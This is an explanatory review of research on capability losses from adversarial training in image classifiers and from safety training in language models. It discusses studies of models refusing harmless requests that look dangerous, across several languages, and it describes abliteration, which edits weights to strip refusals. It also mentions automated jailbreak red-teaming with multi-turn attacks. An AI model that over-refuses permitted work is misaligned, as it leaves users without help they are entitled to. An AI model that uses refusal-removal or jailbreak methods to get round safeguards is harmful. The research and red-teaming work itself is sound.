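The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and they often mislabelled them too. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average score would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had erased the object or turned it into something else. Without those, the model's robust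 accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%. Three researchers are a small sample, but the result suggests that an attack budget of 8 is sometimes large enough to change the right answer.

### The gap in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, but research has continued elsewhere. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations gives consistent improvements beyond those from generated images.

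Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and the accuracy gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is the baseline. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on RobustBench and 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. Neither figure isolates the effect of adversarial training. That would require training the same large network in the ordinary way on the same 300 million generated images.

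On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 had 62.6% standard accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. For models published in 2024, the average was 77.4% and the gap had narrowed to just under 14 points. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. The 30 robust models were on average 8.5 points behind ordinary networks of the same architecture, and one was 0.4 points ahead. The 8.5-point figure is probably too low, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from the networks' original training recipes, and newer recipes do better. The most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% standard accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy, against an attack budget of only 4.

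CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many categories, so a classifier sees far fewer examples of each. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy. Bunzel could match ten robust models to ordinary networks with the same architecture, and the robust models' standard accuracy was 14 points lower on average. This fits the view that much of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

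Developers can also recover some of the lost accuracy by pairing a robust network with an ordinary one. One such pair, MixedNUTS, has 95.2% standard and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it must run both networks on every image.

### Gains in ordinary accuracy

Xie and colleagues wanted to use adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, rather than to defend against attacks. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the signals in each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch of pictures. Adversarial examples produce different means and variances from ordinary pictures, so when a network learns from both together, the rescaling is slightly wrong for each.

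Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate normalisation statistics for the altered pictures and shares nearly all the other parameters. After training, it discards the extra set. They compared it on ImageNet with ordinary training and with adversarial training on the same mixture of pictures:

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 points | +0.4 points |
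| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 points | +0.6 points |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 points | +0.8 points |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 points | +0.8 points |

The accuracy of a stronger network, EfficientNet-B7, rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. On a set of unaltered but unusually difficult photographs, it rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, and the network was also more accurate on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. These gains in reliability don't show that a network can resist a deliberate attack and also be more accurate.

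AdvProp also takes much more computing. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, and AdvProp reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. It used seven times as much computing: one part for training on the ordinary pictures, five for finding the alterations and one for training on the altered pictures. When they limited AdvProp to the same computing as ordinary training, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. They then made a faster version that alters only a fraction of the pictures and reuses calculations from the attack. With the same computing as ordinary training, it reached 76.5%, a gain of 0.3 points.

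### Attack size, model size and data

A smaller attack budget makes a gain more likely. With a budget of 4, Xie and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points even from mixed adversarial training without separate statistics. Earlier studies that found only losses had used a budget of 16. Raising the budget from 4 to 6 made mixed training slightly worse. The smallest EfficientNet did best with AdvProp at a budget of 1.

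The effect on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of alteration. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding unlabelled pictures raised the two figures to 75.1% and 95.8%. Without the extra pictures, the gain in standard accuracy is small enough that it could be chance. Training on rotations probably helps because people do take tilted photographs. Pixel noise designed to fool a network hardly ever occurs in ordinary pictures, so learning to ignore it helps less with them.

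Larger models tend to lose less or gain more. AdvProp added at most 0.4 points to EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points to those larger than B4. But even the large ResNet-200 lost accuracy from mixed training, and Xie and colleagues suggest that architecture matters as well.

Tsipras and colleagues saw gains from adversarial training on small training sets and losses on larger ones. The gains probably arose because altered copies can serve as extra examples when labelled pictures are very scarce. On larger training sets, adding a great many unlabelled or generated pictures shrinks the loss. Training on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures did not remove the loss in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments.

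### Gains on other tasks

Developers with few pictures of their own often use transfer learning, starting from a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet. They can keep the network fixed and train only a simple classifier on its output, or retrain the whole network. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary starting networks on 12 other image collections. The researchers chose the best attack budget for each collection, then measured accuracy in fresh training runs so that a lucky run could not decide the result.

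| New task | Fixed network: ordinary | Fixed network: robust | Retrained: ordinary | Retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With the network fixed, the robust version scored higher on all 12 tasks, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. When the whole network was retrained, the robust version scored higher on eight tasks and about the same on the other four.

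The robust networks were much less accurate on ImageNet, the task they were first trained on. In one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Salman and colleagues think accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. One hypothesis is that robust training makes a network rely on patterns that people also notice, which are more useful for unfamiliar pictures than the fragile patterns that raise ImageNet accuracy.

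The best budget depended on the new task, and was about ten times as large for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as for the other datasets. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size spreads each pixel over many, so the enlarged images have little fine detail for a robust network to miss. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR's size before enlarging them, the differences between the tasks mostly disappeared. The possible gain is smaller on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling breeds apart.

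*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that starting from an adversarially trained network gave higher ordinary accuracy on all six new tasks, with the largest gains where there were few training pictures. The starting network took considerably more computation to train, but many developers can reuse it. Retraining it on unaltered pictures may remove some of its resistance to attack, so developers who also want that resistance would have to test for it.

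### From images to language models

The percentages don't apply to language models. In the image experiments, the attacker can change each image only within a precise limit, and each image has one correct label. Text has no equally natural limit. Raghunathan and colleagues mention swapping words for synonyms as a counterpart to small pixel changes, but an attacker trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot can write any prompt. A defence can also make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, an error that a classifier can't make if it must always choose a label.

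AdvProp has no direct equivalent either, because most language models do not normalise across a batch. Adversarial examples can still improve performance on tasks that involve language. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists a method that used them in training, with leading results reported on answering questions about pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that if classifying tiny pictures into ten categories remains unsolved after this much computing, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible. They mean robust to every attack within a budget, and a developer may settle for less. The ninefold increase in computing would also be prohibitive only if it applied to all of training. A developer who used adversarial examples only in post-training, which usually takes a small share of the computing, would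 need much less extra computing.

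## Language models before and after safety training

The simplest way to find out how much capability a language model loses in safety training is to test it before and after. The result depends on what else the training covers, since RLHF usually rewards helpfulness too, whereas some safety datasets consist almost entirely of refusals.

### The first measurements, 2021 and 2022

The earliest studies used models far weaker than today's, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a prompt instead of training, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which asks for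 the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, but changing the test's format affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. At first, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) and French-to-English translation. The researchers then mixed examples from GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, eight for every RLHF example. This reduced the declines on all the benchmarks and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but InstructGPT still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers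 also tried penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, but in a small version of the model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the lost scores.

People who compared the answers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The benchmarks did not reflect this preference, partly because benchmarks usually test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. About 57% of requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The final training runs for InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

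InstructGPT is weaker evidence about safety than about helpfulness. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less when the prompt didn't, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic text. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that InstructGPT had not been trained for harmlessness, and they included it in their own training. Their paid raters held ordinary conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers. In other conversations, the raters tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two.

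Bai and colleagues found that RLHF considerably lowered small models' average accuracy over seven benchmarks. It raised the average for models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained only the question, but made little difference when the prompt also contained worked examples. Worked examples show a pretrained model what kind of answer to give. Since they removed RLHF's advantage, RLHF probably taught the large models to understand requests better rather than giving them new knowledge. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code, which Bai and colleagues also attributed to better instruction following.

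Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. A model trained to predict which answer raters found more helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which they found less harmful, and vice versa. Larger models trained on both kinds of judgement did better at both. Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

### Reasoning models trained to refuse

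Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a short course of safety training to three of these models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared two datasets of 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same brief thought and an immediate refusal. The other dataset, sampled from an existing collection called SafeChain, has long chains of thought that consider the question before the model responds. Training consisted of five passes through a dataset and took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors.

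The table shows results for s1.1, the main model in the study. The harm score is the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by an automated classifier.

| Version | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
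| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned responses | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's average accuracy by 30.9 points, to below its level before the reasoning training. Training on reasoned responses lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. The two datasets did not make the model equally safe, so it is hard to say which would reduce accuracy less for the same level of safety.

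The harm score also counts mild and serious harms equally. One question that Huang and colleagues present as harmful is how to say an English swear word in Spanish.

Training on short refusals lowered the other two models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. Training on reasoned responses lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, perhaps because the responses came from a larger DeepSeek model and resembled the smaller model's own style. But its harm score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on reasoned responses, and its harm score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

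LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer, so its result doesn't fit the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and safety. Some of the loss may come from training any reasoning model on a small, narrow set of examples. Training the same models on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief thoughts and answers would be a good test of this, but the main comparison has no such control. Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but their evidence covers only a pipeline in which safety training is a separate, final stage.

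### Newer models and selected updates

A year later, a search over training methods gave much smaller capability losses. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system that attacks a model, collects the attacks that work and tries different ways of training the model to resist them. The system can mix ordinary tasks, such as maths problems, into the training. It keeps the update with the largest safety gain, provided the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original did. It then repeats the process from the updated model until no update passes or it reaches a set number of rounds.

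The first column of results below gives the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several conversation turns and that the system did not use in training. GPQA-Diamond tests science reasoning, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge.

| Model | Successful attacks | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 83.8% → 86.9% | 85.7% → 84.9% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
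| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 79.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% → 27.7% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 96.0% → 93.2% |

Three of the four models kept their reasoning and knowledge scores within about a point of the originals, or improved them. Ministral lost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro. These are single runs, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen's 3-point gain is six more correct answers and could be chance. Ministral's loss is more convincing because two other safety methods, A3 and MAGIC, also lowered its scores on both tests. Ministral was the smallest model and the easiest to attack at the start, and either fact might explain why it lost more.

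Some of these good results come from how the system selected updates. It rejected any update that too severely damaged instruction following or the answering of harmless requests, so those scores could not fall far. Instruction-following accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points in all four models, a more consistent change than any in the reasoning scores. The system did not use GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro to select updates, so they are a fairer test of what the models kept.

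One method, MAGIC, had very different effects on the capability of two models. On Qwen it cut successful X-Teaming attacks from 80.5% to 17.0%, and the GPQA-Diamond score rose by 3 points. On DeepSeek it hardly improved safety, with the attack still succeeding 97.5% of the time, and it lowered GPQA-Diamond by 6 points and MMLU-Pro by nearly 7. LIMO also lost capability with hardly any gain in safety.

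### Agents trained for safety and helpfulness in turn

Refusing is often the wrong response for an agent. Suppose a user tells an agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. A safe agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied cases like this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

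Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of transcripts and makes the model more likely to act as in the better one. Plaut trained some models on pairs that differed in safety, some on pairs that differed in helpfulness, some on the two sets in turn, and some on pairs ranked by the average of both scores. Half of the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing.

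Across all these variants, larger gains in safety tended to come with larger losses in helpfulness. The relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77, so the change in one score accounts for 77% of the variation in the other). No variant clearly improved both scores, even when the training aimed to.

The order of training mattered. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against a model trained only for helpfulness. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. One possible reason is that the models had more room to improve in safety, since they started with safety scores of only 1.4 to 1.7 and helpfulness scores of about 2.2 to 2.7. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training didn't work well.

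The scoring makes some loss of helpfulness likely. An agent that asks for the missing dose typically gets 3 for safety but 2 for helpfulness, while one that guesses gets 3 for helpfulness. An agent can still get full marks on both by using its tools to find the right dose and then acting. OpenAI's GPT-5 came fairly close, with 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness. The training data included transcripts from GPT-5 and similar models, but the small models did not learn to do the same.

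So the straight line describes what this training did to these models, and an agent can do better. Training for the combined goal did no better, possibly because it had far fewer usable pairs than training for either goal alone. Plaut tested only one training method and one benchmark, and the experiments still took about 400 days of GPU time.

### Who bears the cost across languages

An average can also hide a loss of helpfulness that affects some users more than others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions that lacked safeguards, using harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They tested the models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An automated judge saw both answers and chose the more helpful one.

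No public version of these models without safety training exists, so Yoon and colleagues instead used copies from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. This process, called abliteration, finds a direction in the model's internal signals that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction.

In the table, 50% means the judge favoured the two versions equally. A higher figure means the stand-in did better and safety training reduced capability.

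| Model | Stand-in's score, English | Stand-in's score, other languages | Harmful English requests answered by the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 83.8% |

The stand-in scored 19 points higher in other languages than in English with Gemma, and 11 points higher with Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages give up more for safety. Llama showed almost no difference. With a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, the stand-in scored about 10 points lower outside English.

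The weakest part of the study is its use of abliterated models as stand-ins for unaligned ones. Abliteration removes refusals but not everything else that safety training taught. Llama's stand-in still gave safe responses to about 70% of harmful English requests, so it was hardly unaligned, and comparing it with the original is a poor way to measure how much safety training reduces capability. Abliteration can also damage a model's other abilities. On ordinary tests in several languages, the stand-ins usually scored a little below the originals, and Gemma's scored 4.8 points lower in Chinese.

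The judge may have preferred the safety-trained Gemma and Qwen2.5 overall only because this kind of damage made their stand-ins worse than models that had never had safety training, so its scores don't establish a negative tax. The gap between languages is more trustworthy, because Gemma's stand-in lost more skill in the other languages than in English, which should have made the gap smaller. On everyday requests that don't look dangerous, the gap shrank to 6 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5, so it seems to arise mainly where safety training makes a model cautious.

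Yoon and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, training two copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary ones. In English, the copy without safety data scored 57.9% against the safety-trained copy, so safety training made the answers modestly worse. In four other languages, the copy without safety data averaged 41.6%, so safety training made the answers better. This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3 model but can't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5.

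### Losses that benchmark averages miss

A model can keep its average score and still become less useful. Its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, may get worse. In Askell and colleagues' example, a calibrated model's answers are right 80% of the time when given with 80% confidence. Its responses may also become less varied, which is a problem for someone who wants ten different ideas, or a different story each day.

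The usual way of scoring benchmarks can't detect a loss of calibration or variety. In multiple-choice tests, Ouyang and colleagues gave the model a point if it assigned the highest probability to the right option, whether that probability was 51% or 99%. For written answers, they took the most likely word at every step, which hid the range of answers the model could give. People who compare one answer from each model can't see a lack of variety either. Variety matters most in open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up over half of OpenAI's customer requests.

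InstructGPT showed some signs of poor calibration. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome depended on too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility. Another test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences that differed only in a detail such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she". Neither sentence was more correct, but when the model was told to be respectful, its probabilities favored one of them more strongly, and not always the stereotyped one. This evidence is only suggestive, and it comes from a model that is now several years old.

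More recent evidence suggests that training for skill can harm calibration too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at recognising questions that have no answer. To know which stage of training made a safety-trained reasoning model overconfident, a developer would therefore have to test it before the safety training as well.

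Answers can also become less informative without turning into refusals. On two of Yoon and colleagues' three sets of requests, differences in refusal rates were too small to explain most of the judge's preferences. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reasons for preferring one were more usable detail and broader coverage. Yoon and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training makes answers less informative. But the reasons include cases in which the judge preferred the safety-trained version, so they are better evidence of what the judge valued than of what the training removed.

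### Added training and mixed training

Huang, Zheng and Plaut all added safety training to models that their developers had already finished. Their results show the effect of that added stage, but they are a poor guide to how much capability a leading company's model loses to safety training, because the company can train for safety and capability together. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of the last training stage of its R1 model, which aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". A loss that appears after ten minutes of training on refusals alone might not appear in a model trained this way.

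Most of the models in these experiments were also small by the standards of leading companies, so Bai and colleagues' warning about small models still applies. But size doesn't explain all the differences, since Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models lost accuracy while Bai and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model gained it. Bai and colleagues started from a raw pretrained model and rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Huang and colleagues started from models already tuned for reasoning and taught them only how to respond to harmful questions.

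To measure how much capability a model loses to the safety data in a mixed training run, a developer would need to repeat the run without that data and change nothing else. Yoon and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, but few outside the largest companies could afford it for a leading model, and those companies rarely publish such paired runs. Some of them train "helpful-only" models without the safety data. Yoon and colleagues note that companies keep these models from the public and usually build them as tools for attacking other systems, so they might not be clean baselines even if outsiders could test them. GPT-5's scores in Plaut's data show that one model can be both fairly safe and fairly helpful, but they don't show whether GPT-5 would have been more helpful without its safety training.

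## Why safety training erodes skills, and how the loss is reduced

Image classifiers probably lose accuracy in adversarial training mostly because they have too little data. A language model loses skills it already had because safety training changes weights that those skills also use, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the safety data contain no algebra, nothing in the training corrects the damage to the model's algebra.

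Forgetting is one of several causes. Sun and colleagues, who treat safety training as one stage in a sequence of lessons, note that poor data, a badly specified goal or a badly calibrated tendency to refuse can also lower scores. Forgetting is the cause researchers understand best, and most of the remedies address it.

### Forgetting and distance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. When both methods reached the same score on the new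 task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while fine-tuning damaged them.

The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task:

*KL = average of log(probability before training / probability after training)*

The average is over the answers the original model would give. The divergence is zero if training has not changed the model's answers and grows as previously likely answers become rare.

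To test this more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many different ways. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In the language models it accounted for 71%. The researchers also worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

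*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning on answers collected once, before training, did not give the same advantage, but fine-tuning on fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

Neither paper tested safety training, but their results fit what happened to the reasoning models in the last section. One of those models lost 31 points from training on short refusals, which were very unlike its usual long chains of thought.

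A model trained on its own answers can still forget a good deal if choosing answers for high reward changes it too much. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a 3-billion-parameter model write several answers to each request, then trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. Over many rounds, the reward kept rising while scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling.

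### A geometric model of the tax

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how much capability a language model must lose for a given gain in safety. It assumes that the model represents concepts as directions in its internal signals, which are long lists of numbers. Shifting the signals in one direction makes the model safer, and shifting them in another makes it better at some skill. The angle between the two directions is *α*. Training can shift the signals by a total distance of at most *B*, because RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting from its starting point.

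Suppose training changes the skill by an amount *ΔC*. That uses up a distance *ΔC* along the capability direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance left for moving at right angles to it is √(*B*² − *ΔC*²). A move along the capability direction contributes to safety in proportion to cos *α*, and a move at right angles contributes in proportion to sin *α*. Adding the two gives the largest possible gain in safety, *ΔS*:

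*ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)*

This curve is the Pareto frontier between safety and the skill. If the directions are at right angles, a developer can use the whole budget on safety without changing the skill. At other angles, the largest safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged is *B* sin *α*.

Young defines the tax rate, *τ*, as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction. For one skill, this is cos² *α*. For several skills, Young projects the safety direction onto the space spanned by the skills' directions. The safety gain available without changing any of the skills is then *B*√(1 − *τ*).

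Part of the tax rate should shrink as models grow. A model represents more features than its signals have dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap a little. Between two random directions in *d* dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/*d*. With *m* skills that have nothing to do with safety, the tax rate is roughly:

*τ = τ₀ + m/d*

With 100 such skills, the second term is about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and about 0.012 in one with 8,192. It stops shrinking if the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

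The first term, *τ₀*, doesn't depend on model size. It comes from overlaps between tasks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation. Chemistry may be similar, since making useful compounds requires the same knowledge as making dangerous ones. Young expects arithmetic and translation to overlap with safety only by accident. A developer could test this by measuring whether each skill's tax rate keeps falling or levels off as models in the same family get larger. Young leaves this test to future work.

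### What the tax rate leaves out

Squaring the projection removes its sign, and the sign determines whether safety training helps or harms a skill. Take a budget of *B* = 1 and two skills, one with cos *α* = 0.3 and the other with cos *α* = −0.3:

| | cos *α* = 0.3 | cos *α* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Safety gain from a full push for safety | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the skill from that push | +0.3 | −0.3 |
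| Largest safety gain with the skill held fixed | 0.954 | 0.954 |

Both skills have the same tax rate, but the first improves and the second gets worse. A developer who held the first skill fixed would give up some safety to prevent it from improving.

The frontier equation keeps the sign, and Young derives a negative tax from it. But the paper also describes an angle of zero as the case where the trade-off is unavoidable. At that angle the equation reduces to *ΔS* = *ΔC*, so safety and the skill rise together. The worst conflict is at 180 degrees. Young also predicts that the skills with the highest tax rates will lose the most in safety training, but by the model's equation, a skill with cos *α* = 0.5 would have a high tax rate and gain a lot. Similarly, part of *τ₀* could be a permanent benefit.

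The model is also only a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a small change as proportional to the change's size. This works poorly for a skill that no small change to the AI can improve. Any small change then makes the skill worse, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the change's size. Young defines the capability direction as the one in which the skill improves fastest, but here no direction improves it.

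Young's model treats the effects of training as linear, and the curvature it leaves out probably matters a lot in practice. If the effects were purely linear, training an AI model on something unrelated would improve its other skills about as often as it damaged them. Researchers mostly see damage, as one would expect if long pretraining has left the AI model near a peak on many skills. Young's model should therefore be more accurate for skills with plenty of room to improve. It also describes average inputs, so it doesn't predict how much skill an AI model would lose by being trained to resist a determined attacker.

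### Moving less

The simplest remedy is to undo part of the training. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

*new weights = (1 − w) × weights before + w × weights after*

They compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or outputs, and several other methods. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and old skills than nearly all of them. They also tried mixing pretraining text into the training, up to four times as much as the RLHF data. This did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because even that much text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

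If a model starts near a peak on its old skills, averaging could work because going half as far gives about half the gain in safety but only about a quarter of the loss in skill. If the changes were linear, as in Young, both the gain and the loss would halve.

Lin and colleagues then chose a different value of *w* for each third of the network's layers. This raised the reading comprehension score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of its answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are over the fully trained Zephyr, so they show only that averaging recovered some of the lost skill, and Lin and colleagues say that it did not eliminate the tax. The judge compared how helpful the answers were, so its preferences are little evidence of whether the model stayed safe.

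Sun and colleagues did measure safety. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 safety examples and tried several remedies. In this table, a higher score is better in every column:

| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | General knowledge | Short factual questions | Coping with adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
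| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| With weight averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 2.2 | 73.8 |
| With low-rank updates | 95.5 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 0.7 | 69.8 |
| With general data mixed in | 70.4 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 3.5 | 75.4 |
| With projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 3.6 | 69.7 |

Averaging recovered 4.4 of the 7 points lost in instruction following, but it also removed more than half of the safety gain.

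Low-rank updates limit the number of directions in which training can change the weights. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix and trains a much simpler matrix that is added to it. At rank 1, the simplest setting, the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

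Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried this in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, using the same kind of short refusals that had done so much damage in the earlier experiment. They found that ordinary fine-tuning spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers, although other research suggests that refusing takes only one or a few. With rank-1 updates, three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed close to their original scores in maths, science and coding. The smallest improved slightly, and the largest lost a little in coding. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

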